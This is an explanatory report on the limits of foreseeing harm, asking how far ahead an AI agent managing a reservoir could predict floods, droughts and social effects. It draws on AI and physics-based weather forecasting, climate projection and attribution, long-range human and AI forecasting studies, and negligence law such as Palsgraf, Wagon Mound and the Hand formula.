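They collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for the month, finding 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Their main finding was that HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, had smaller errors on these records than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at nearly all lead times, although the AI models mostly beat it on ordinary weather. The further an event exceeded the old record, the further the AI forecasts fell short, as if they were capped near the most extreme value in their training data.

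*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) qualified this result by showing that the ranking depends on the score. HRES missed 47% of heat records, compared with 73% for the AI model Aurora. But 65% of the heat records that HRES forecast never happened, compared with 29% of Aurora's. If researchers test only days when a record was broken, as the main comparison in the April study did, false alarms don't count and HRES scores better. One alternative score penalizes false alarms about three times as heavily as misses, and the AI models usually do better on it at longer lead times. Most people planning for floods would want a score that penalizes misses more heavily than false alarms.

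The models contained roughly similar information about extremes, and most of the difference in their scores came from calibration. The AI models also made single forecasts, which their training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes, and that average is rarely a record.

Ensembles did better on record heat. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN, with IFS ENS on records set in 2022, and both AI ensembles scored better at every lead time from 12 hours to 5 days. Between 39% and 45% of the records lay above every member of IFS ENS, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. Some misses are inevitable, because selecting record days selects days that turned out hotter than anyone had good reason to expect. Calibration is a fairer test, and the AI ensembles did better on that too. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as IFS ENS forecast, and 0.97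 times as often as FGN forecast.

The generalization that AI models do worse on record-breaking extremes no longer holds. But the reversal covers only one year and one variable, and it partly depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. The main results use ECMWF's own operational estimates of past temperatures. Against another standard dataset, IFS ENS was better at some times of day. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, but 50–52% of records were still above every member of the FGN and GenCast ensembles.

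Results for wind are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, FGN predicted the probabilities of where the storm would go better than IFS ENS did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, and their ensembles still had calibration errors. A port authority could use such a system to decide whether to prepare for a storm, but if it also relied on the system's peak wind forecasts, it could build for winds that are too weak.

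The important gap for the reservoir is extreme rain. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because they doubted the quality of the data, and Price and colleagues kept it out of their main results for the same reason. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature.

### Two kinds of predictability

Even an ensemble depends on knowing the current state of the atmosphere, and that knowledge is of little use after a few weeks. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz distinguished two kinds of prediction. The first uses today's weather to forecast which states will follow and in what order. The second ignores the order and predicts how the statistics of the weather will change when something outside the atmosphere changes, such as sea temperature or the amount of greenhouse gas in the air.

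Outside conditions affect any single day only slightly, but their influence shows up in averages. Suppose that a warm ocean raises a region's temperature by 1°C in some winters, and a cool ocean lowers it by 1°C in others. Daily temperatures vary around that shifted level with a standard deviation of 4°C. A forecaster who knows that the ocean is warm can give a 60% chance that 14 January will be warmer than normal. The Brier score is 0.24, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, so the skill score is a negligible 0.04.

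The average temperature over a whole winter is easier to predict than the temperature on a single day. Weather persists for days at a time, so 90 days might amount to 16 independent spells. Averaging 16 spells divides the noise by √16, from 4°C to 1°C, while the ocean's effect is still 1°C. The chance of a warmer-than-normal winter is now 84% and the skill score is 0.47, although the forecaster knows no more about any particular day.

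The invented ocean affects the weather more strongly than most real ones, but real seasonal forecasts also depend on ocean conditions. The strongest influence is the tropical Pacific, which alternates between a warm phase, El Niño, and a cool one, La Niña. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues report that ECMWF predicted the 2024 change from El Niño to La Niña well. In 2025 the Pacific had no strong warm or cool influence, and Haiden and Chevallier describe the skill of that year's seasonal forecasts as modest. The forecasts captured the large-scale pattern of summer temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere but missed a cold winter in North America.

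In a strong El Niño year, the agent might be able to make a useful forecast of the dry season, while in a neutral year it might have little more than the base rate. The predictability horizon for the reservoir's four-month shortage can therefore change from year to year, and the agent can often tell beforehand which kind of year it is in.

Skill also doesn't fall steadily with lead time. Weeks 3 and 4 are hard to forecast because most of the information in the starting state has been lost and a weekly average is too short for the ocean's influence to stand out. ECMWF calls this range a "very challenging forecasting timescale" in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026). AI has made less difference here than in the first two weeks. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) found that the method behind AIFS ENS beat the physics-based ensemble at this range on raw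 forecasts, but was merely competitive after they removed the effect of each model's systematic errors.

### Decades ahead

Projections of global warming depend almost entirely on outside conditions. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day in 2080, but adding greenhouse gas traps heat, and the average temperature rises whatever order the storms come in. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and the number rose to 14 when they accounted for the difference between assumed and actual emissions.

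That adjustment separates errors about physics from errors about people. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, did this systematically, with 15 climate models and three scenarios for future emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each model run and divided the total variance among the projections into three parts:

$$T(t) = V + M(t) + S(t)$$

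$V$ is natural variability, the wiggles around the smooth curves, which they treated as constant. $M$ is the disagreement among models given the same emissions. $S$ is the difference between emissions scenarios, which depends on human choices. Some invented numbers, in thousandths of a squared degree, show how the shares change even though the natural variability doesn't:

| Years ahead | Natural variability | Model differences | Human choices |
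|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 (60%) | 3 (30%) | 1 (10%) |
| 30 | 6 (10%) | 40 (67%) | 14 (23%) |
| 90 | 6 (2%) | 54 (18%) | 240 (80%) |

Hawkins and Sutton found that the main source of uncertainty in global temperature projections changes over time. Natural variability matters most in the first years, then differences between models, and by the end of the century, how much people choose to emit. In a small region such as the British Isles, natural variability remains important for longer. Their 2011 study of rainfall found that emissions scenarios contributed little to the uncertainty, and that variability and model differences dominated throughout.

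Because the method fits a smooth curve to a single run, it can count a slow natural swing as part of the trend. Lehner and colleagues (2020) checked it against models that had each been run many times under the same scenario. The potential error was under 20% for global averages but up to 50% for some regions.

Better models can reduce $M$, and better knowledge of the ocean can reduce $V$ in forecasts of the next few years. Forecasters can't reduce $S$ by studying the climate, so they make conditional projections, one for each path that emissions might take. An agent whose actions affect the outcome could likewise forecast what would follow from each of its options.

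### How much a cause changes the odds

Event attribution applies the same reasoning to a particular disaster. Scientists run a large ensemble of the world as it is and another of a world without some cause, usually human greenhouse gas emissions. They count how often an event at least as severe occurs in each. If the probability is $p_1$ with the cause and $p_0$ without it, the fraction of attributable risk is

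$$\text{FAR} = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose a flood-producing storm has a yearly probability of 0.01 without the cause and 0.04 with it. The fraction of the risk attributable to the cause is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. On average, three of every four such storms in the changed climate are extra, but nobody can identify which ones. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) examined the European heatwave of 2003 in the first major study of this kind. They concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer that hot, which means a fraction of at least 0.5.

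After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one group of researchers concluded that it was mainly natural, and another that it probably wouldn't have happened without warming. Otto and colleagues (2012) showed that both could be right because they had addressed different questions. Natural variability explained most of the heatwave's size, while warming had roughly tripled the frequency of heatwaves that large.

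Hannart and colleagues (2016) made a further distinction, between a cause that an event needed and a cause that was enough to produce it. If warming never prevents a storm that would otherwise have occurred, then 0.75 is the probability that a given storm needed the warming. The probability that warming is enough to bring a storm in a year that would otherwise have had none is much lower:

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} = \frac{0.03}{0.99} \approx 0.03$$

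An investigator can trace a storm back to its cause with fair confidence, even though someone who observed the same cause today would still think a storm next year very unlikely.

If such a storm has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in twenty years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. At 4% a year, it is 56%. If the water authority has good reason to believe the higher figure, it can foresee that a flood of this kind will more likely than not happen within twenty years. It can't foresee the year, the streets or the people, and a better weather model won't change that. The frequency of a kind of harm can be foreseeable much further ahead than its time, place and victims, which matters because negligence law also deals with kinds of harm. But foreseeing the frequency requires that outside conditions drive it and that a model gets their effect roughly right. For rain over one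 river basin, it is still doubtful that models can do this.

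## How far ahead can people and AI systems foresee social effects?

The reservoir's slowest effect depends on how farmers and home buyers respond, over twenty years, to the way the agent runs the river. No physical law determines what they will do, so evidence about how far ahead anyone can foresee such responses has to come from forecasters who recorded probabilities and then waited for the outcomes.

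### Forecasts from 1988

Very few researchers have waited 25 years to score forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether secession, war or negotiation would change particular borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

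The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They wanted questions easier than naming the US president 25 years ahead, but harder than judging whether Pakistan or Iceland was likelier to build a nuclear bomb. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

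The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column applies the skill formula to these rounded scores, so it is approximate.

| Topic | Years ahead | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists | Specialists' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
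| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The zero in the first row means little, because only one country on the lists (Pakistan, in 1998) declared and tested a bomb within five years. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had about half the error of the base rate. They had given an average of 72% to the countries that went on to do so and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. The comparison also unfairly favored the base rate, because it used the true frequency of change, which nobody knew in 1988.

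In forecasts about borders, specialists did no better than generalists, however far ahead they looked. Both groups' errors also grew about two and a half times as fast with lead time, and by 25 years they had lost most of their forecasting skill.

Tetlock and his co-authors considered two explanations for the difference. Rushed conditions can't account for it, because the nuclear specialists were equally rushed. The better explanation is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has comparably firm principles for predicting when a border will move. They suggest that someone could reproduce most of the nuclear specialists' forecasts with a handful of questions: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether an alliance could reassure it or sanctions could stop it. The specialists' advantage remained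 when the researchers counted only the hard cases, so it didn't come only from ruling out easy ones such as Sweden and Brazil.

Specialists aren't generally better at shorter-range forecasts either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters, who have proven top forecasting records. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

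So the water authority should ask whether a particular effect depends on slow, visible constraints, as a bomb programme does, rather than assume that an agent can foresee settlement patterns because it has read everything geographers have written about them. New houses need roads, sewers and permits, which take years and leave records. Whether a region's farmers will give up after two bad seasons may be more like the border questions.

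Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study had small samples, crude measures of expertise, too little time and a poor probability scale. The scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so a forecaster who thought a country had a 4% chance had to write 0%, and 65% of all the forecasts were zeros. They also concede that they had posed "easy questions in a placid period of history". The nuclear results depend on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

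One of their checks tested how a rare disaster would have changed the scores. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% to a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, while the generalists gave 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used in those ten years, the specialists' Brier score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the generalists (lower is better). A good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of good judgment about catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

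### Small risks over long periods

The 25-year questions asked for cumulative risk, the chance that something happens at least once during a period. If the chance in each year is $f$ and the years are independent, the chance over $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely, and raising it to the power $T$ gives the chance of getting through all $T$ years. Tetlock and colleagues use nuclear war as their example. If the chance of war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Adding up the yearly risks would mistakenly give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%.

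The forecasters did better than either shortcut, but most of those who saw a real risk in the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Someone who estimates a 20% risk over five years should estimate 36% over ten and 67% over twenty-five, if the annual risk stays constant.

A harm-avoidance standard can build in the same mistake. If the agent reviews its plan each year and looks only one year ahead, it may find a 1% chance of ruining the valley and approve the plan every time, without ever assessing the risk over the plan's whole life.

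But the formula assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly risk. An agent that compounds its average estimate will overstate the long-run risk whenever it is unsure about the yearly one. Suppose the agent thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% a year or zero. The average is 1%, which compounds to about 63% over a century, but the risk over a century is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 43%.

### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

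Luke Muehlhauser, working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to score long-range forecasts made over past decades. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could learn little of value from the attempt.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without giving any standard of reliability. Others were precise but difficult to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources give figures only for other years, and it isn't clear what counts as a city. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and without them, a forecaster who is right half the time could be well calibrated or badly overconfident. There was usually no base rate or simple rival method to compare the forecasts with, and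 often nobody had planned to check whether they came true.

Muehlhauser did find some evidence on forecasts made about a year ahead. In Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters were well above chance at 375 days, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Their accuracy may fall slowly with lead time, but most of the project's questions ran for only one to six months.

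*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, uses much more data: about 45,000 predictions from each of two forecasting websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. People's forecasts on any one question generally became more accurate as its resolution approached. But forecasts on questions that took years to resolve were about as accurate as those on questions that took weeks, or very slightly more accurate.

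The likely reason is that people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future. "Will the world's population exceed five billion in ten years?" is easier to answer than "Will this share price rise tomorrow?", even though its lead time is thousands of times longer. Mixing such questions makes it impossible to estimate a single predictability horizon. Depending on the method, niplav's estimates ran from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years, billions of times the age of the universe.

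To measure how far ahead an agent can predict, the authority has to ask it the same question at different lead times. For example, it could ask the agent every year until 2040 how many houses will stand on the flood plain in 2040. If it pools the agent's forecasts on all questions instead, it may only learn which questions were easy.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now match, or nearly match, the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores probability forecasts. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and interest rates, and half come from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system,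 built by Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects mainly that the human scores come from a single session in July 2024, when forecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. The AI systems have since answered entirely different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute accepts becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far tend to involve short lead times and data series, where computers have the advantage.

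The company also argues that some systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench includes the current market price in its questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this further using 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had repeated the price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. On a scale where answering 50% every time earns 50, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Those models lack the search tools that the leading entries use, so their score of 51.5 understates what AI can do without the price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and only they and Cassi's system came close to showing that they could improve on the market.

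This matters more for an agent than for the contest. There is no prediction market on whether the farmers in one valley will sell their farms, so an agent that forecasts well by adjusting a market price would have no price to start from.

Live contests address the complaint about the 2024 baseline. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten AI bots and a team of ten human professionals answer the same new questions, with the professionals' forecasts hidden from the bots. The bots trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer, far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't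 compete with the best people, changed his mind within a year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he shows a leaderboard from another Metaculus contest with a bot in first place, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

All of this evidence is about the near future. The spring tournament's questions resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes questions about periods from a week to ten years, but it ranks systems by question type, not lead time, and its ten-year questions can't resolve before 2034. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December. Authorities have no published curve showing how quickly an AI agent's forecasts become less accurate between three months and three years ahead.

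### Events and the effects of an act

An agent choosing between two releases has to know what difference its choice would make. These contests test only predictions of what will happen, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can avoid harm.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) separates three kinds of forecast. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that farms in a valley will close next year. A conditional forecast gives the chance that they will close if an AI agent holds back water. A causal forecast gives how much holding back water would change the chance that they close. The agent needs the causal forecast but can easily mistake the conditional one for it.

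Some invented numbers show how. Suppose half of all years are drought years. In a drought, the agent holds back water 80% of the time, and the chance of farm closures is 30%. In an ordinary year it holds back water 20% of the time, and the chance is 10%. Suppose too that the farms use wells, so holding back the water makes no difference to them. Most years in which the agent holds back water are droughts, so the chance of closures in those years is

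$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

The same sum with the weights reversed gives 14% for the years when it releases water. The conditional forecasts are exactly right, but an agent that read them as causal would believe that holding back water nearly doubles the risk to farms.

The agent can avoid this error by comparing drought years only with other drought years, where the chance is 30% whatever it does. Real cases have many such background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster, but Alexander notes that for an AI the only obstacle is cost. The method still fails if the agent leaves out a condition that matters. At least one company is already trying a similar method, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

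Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at this task. The test is a year old, and the institute is working on a better one.

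Causal forecasts are harder to test because real events can't be rerun under different conditions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build competing civilizations. A forecaster reads a report on the state of a game and answers questions about its future. The computer then continues the game and scores the answers. It can also run two games from the same saved position with one thing changed, which lets researchers measure the effect of that change. They can ask about any lead time and generate as many rare disasters as they need.

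A game with fixed rules is much simpler than a river valley, so a high score wouldn't show that an agent can foresee what its releases will do to a town. Alexander hopes only that the gap between an AI's ordinary and causal forecasts is similar in the game and in the world, even if both kinds of forecast are easier in the game.

### Chains of consequences

Another approach has the AI imagine the consequences before it acts. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for advice. A language model drafts an answer to a user. A second model lists events that could follow if somebody acted on it, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its timing as days, months or years. It then identifies the groups of people these events would affect and describes how each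 group would fare. The first model rewrites its answer using these predictions.

The researchers had GPT-4o compare the rewritten answers with those from other methods. One of these methods has several models debate. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and imagined the consequences, the rewritten answers beat the debate method's on 99%, 61% and 50% of prompts in three existing safety tests, and lost on 0%, 18% and 39%. Those tests consist largely of openly harmful requests, so they are a poor measure of foresight. To test foresight, the researchers made a set of 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone followed the advice. Their method was more than 20% better than the alternatives at recognizing these.

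The weakness is the method used to decide which prompts were harmful. A language model wrote the prompts and proposed possible long-term consequences, and human annotators used common sense to judge whether each chain of reasoning led to harm. Nobody checked these judgments by following the advice and observing the results. The result shows that simulating consequences helps a model's judgments match people's about which harms are plausible. People's sense of what was plausible about borders in 1997 was a poor guide to 2022, and stronger models than those of 2025 wouldn't fix this, because the correct answers were themselves defined by what people found plausible.

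The team also tried a historical case, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, with the names and dates removed. The simulation predicted investigations and public outrage. But the prompt still described software that detects an emissions test and changes the engine's behaviour to pass it, so any model trained on news coverage of the scandal could recognise the case and repeat what actually happened.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't model how uncertain each step is. The arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose the reservoir agent cuts the valley's water and imagines what follows: farmers plant less, the packing plant closes, its workers leave, the school shuts, and the remaining families move away. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole chain is

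$$0.8^5 = 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 33\%$$

Each link is likely, but the chain as a whole probably won't happen. Small errors in the links' estimated probabilities also make a large difference. A five-step chain has a 17% chance if each step has a 70% chance, and a 59% chance if each step has a 90% chance. Labels such as "high likelihood" are much too coarse to show that difference. The links may also not hold at all. Of the errors found in the simulated chains, 71.6% were causal, meaning that an event didn't properly follow from the one before.

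The total chance of harm is higher than the chance of this one chain of events, because families could also leave for other reasons. If three independent chains each had a 33% chance of emptying the valley, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 70%. An agent that dismisses each chain as unlikely could therefore miss a harm that is likely overall.

The second is that an agent's mistakes tend to cluster. If 80% is the agent's general accuracy at judging such steps, multiplying assumes that an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more likely. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, tracked language-model agents through long tasks and found that their errors were clustered in time. With clustered errors, the chance of getting all five steps right can be well above 33%, but an agent that gets one wrong is likely to get several wrong. The agents also kept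 taking sensible-looking actions after their picture of the overall task had become false. They were tracking databases and puzzles, not predicting social change, but an agent that keeps managing a valley according to an outdated picture of who lives there would fail in the same way.

### Can an agent know its own horizon?

Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no agent can work out, for every environment, how far ahead it can predict. To find this limit in a chaotic system, an agent would have to verify that its predictions stay within tolerance from every possible starting point. Ganguly links this to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. If the argument holds, a standard can't rely on agents always to recognize where their foresight runs out and stop forecasting there.

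Ganguly gives only a sketch of a proof. Even if the result holds, the authority could still measure how well a particular agent forecasts a particular river, just as programmers can show that a particular program will stop despite Turing's result. The authority would need a few hundred scored forecasts, which it can get for three-day floods, rather than a proof that covers every environment.

The authority can't get results soon enough to check the agent's forecasts about settlement. The usual alternative to waiting is a backtest, in which a forecaster predicts past events as if they hadn't happened yet. This works for a weather model that has no data from the test years, but a language model has usually been trained on text about the events it is supposed to predict. According to Good Judgment, when the Financial Times tested an AI system on past interest-rate decisions, it went back only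 to November 2024 and had to control for information the model had already been trained on. A fair twenty-year backtest would need a model trained only on text from before 2006. That model would be so different from the agent running the reservoir that the authority could learn little about the agent from the older model's score.

### Where the weather analogy weakens

Weather forecasting methods partly carry over to social effects. A Brier score can measure the accuracy of forecasts about nuclear proliferation as well as rain. Tetlock's results also look rather like the difference between weather and climate, in that slow-moving quantities with well-understood causes stay predictable for longer. But societies lack several properties that make the atmosphere easier to forecast.

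Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast of a water shortage can change whether the event happens, because people react to it. Suppose the agent announces a 70% chance of a shortage in four months, households use less water, and the reservoir lasts until the rains. An authority that scored the forecast only by whether the shortage happened would count it as a miss and penalize the agent for a useful warning. The same announcement could also make a shortage more likely, if farmers pump all they can before restrictions begin. Forecasts of nuclear proliferation have this problem too. One specialist in 1997 thought that Israel and the United States were watching the Middle East and would make it difficult to build a bomb there, so the warnings helped determine the outcome.

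The agent can partly deal with this by forecasting what will happen if there is a public appeal to save water and what will happen if there isn't. But only the forecast for the option actually taken can be scored.

Weather also repeats, so researchers can test a model on hundreds of start dates and thousands of stations, though they still struggle to score the rarest extremes. Tetlock and colleagues call the lack of feedback from a "single run of history" their study's deepest shortcoming. Nobody knows whether the risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a tiny fraction of that. Even at 5% a year, there was a 28% chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years, so its absence is only weak evidence that the risk was low. The authority could pool records from hundreds of other river valleys, but those valleys differ in laws, crops and politics, and a national recession would hit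 many of them at once, so they wouldn't count as hundreds of independent trials.

The last difference, which is specific to agents, is that the reservoir agent changes what it is trying to predict, whereas a weather forecaster doesn't affect the weather. If the agent prevents small floods for ten years, people build on the flood plain, and the old records of flood damage no longer show what a large flood would do. Forecasters already have this kind of trouble with AI itself. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI had solved one by September. Base rates from before a technology arrives are a poor guide to what happens once it is in use, and twenty years of data from the valley would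 describe a place the agent had been changing throughout.

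## What do the law and AI developers' rules expect to be foreseen?

Court rulings on what people should have foreseen come mostly from negligence, the part of tort law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused an injury, and that the link between the breach and the injury is close enough to justify liability, which lawyers call proximate cause. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American courts may consider foreseeability when they assess duty, breach and proximate cause.

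### The fireworks and the oil

Helen Palsgraf was standing on a station platform when two railway guards helped a man onto a moving train. He dropped a small package wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform. The scales hit Palsgraf, and she sued the railway.

New York's highest court rejected her claim. In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Cardozo (1928) wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". The guards might have perceived a risk to the package, but nothing about the package suggested danger to a woman standing far away.

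Judge William Andrews disagreed with Cardozo. He thought that a careless person wrongs everyone the carelessness injures, and that courts must then decide how far to follow the consequences. They can't find a stopping point by logic, since a murder in Sarajevo may lead to an assassination in London twenty years later, so they choose one for reasons of convenience and rough justice. Andrews thought they should consider, among other things, remoteness in time and space, because other causes are more likely to intervene as the distance grows. He set no limit in days or miles, and said there were no fixed rules.

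The two approaches raise different questions about someone who buys a house on the reservoir's flood plain fifteen years from now. Under Cardozo's approach, a court would ask whether the water authority could perceive a risk to future residents. Under Andrews's, it would ask how much the intervening decisions of planners, builders and banks had contributed to the harm.

A fire in Sydney Harbour produced two more leading cases. In 1951 a ship called the Wagon Mound spilled furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf where welders were working and caught fire about two days later. The wharf's owners sued. The trial judge found that the ship's operators couldn't have been expected to know the oil would burn on water, but they were still liable under an English rule from 1921 because the damage was a direct result of the spill.

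The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, abandoned that rule in 1961. It held that people are liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The judges warned against hindsight, noting that "after the event even a fool is wise". They also said that a person who could reasonably have foreseen the intervening events shouldn't escape liability just because the damage was indirect.

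The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued separately, with different evidence. This time the courts found that the Wagon Mound's engineer should have known a fire was possible, though very unlikely. In the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)* (1966, usually cited by its 1967 report), Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable person neglects a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The ship's operators were liable because stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

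The courts found the same fire unforeseeable in one case and foreseeable in the other. The wharf's owners had a reason not to argue that it was foreseeable, because their own welders had kept working beside the oil. Legal foreseeability depends on the evidence the parties choose to present. A scored record of forecasts would give courts firmer evidence, at least for harms as frequent as the town's floods.

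### The Hand formula

Lord Reid's weighing of risk against expense has a well-known American version. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier. One of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

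Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away ($P$), the injury if she does ($L$), and the burden of adequate precautions ($B$). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

$$B < P \times L$$

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and made it bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

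The formula has no term for time, so it gives a loss in twenty years the same weight as an equally likely loss tomorrow. Time matters indirectly, through $P$. Hand noted that the danger is greater if a storm threatens, so the right value of $P$ depends on both how often barges break loose in general and what the owner can know that day.

Juries rarely multiply the likelihood of harm by its severity. Abungu describes them as considering both, along with possible precautions, as a reasonable person would. Some scholars think the formula requires too little care. Gregory Keating argues that people should avoid physical harm as far as they reasonably can, even when a precaution costs more than the expected loss.

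American courts mostly don't require a defendant to have foreseen the exact injury. Suppose two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they exposed people to the same range of dangers. At the proximate cause stage, the injury usually has to be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. Lawyers argue over how broadly to describe the harm. A flooded householder would say the foreseeable harm was flooding downstream, while the authority would describe the particular gate, storm and blocked culvert and say nobody could have predicted the combination.

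The householder's description is closer to what forecasters can predict at long range. As with the storms in the attribution example, an agent may be able to foresee decades ahead how often a kind of harm will occur without knowing the year or the victims. But a description can also be too general. Almost any decision about a river could eventually hurt someone, so if "harm to residents" were specific enough, the harm from almost any such decision would count as foreseeable.

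### Deadlines for claims

Negligence law seldom specifies how far ahead a person must foresee harm, but it does limit how long a victim has to sue. In England, for example, someone injured through negligence usually has three years, counted from the injury or from when they first learned of it. Legislators set these limits mainly because evidence deteriorates and defendants need to know when they can no longer be sued, so the limits don't measure how far ahead anyone can predict.

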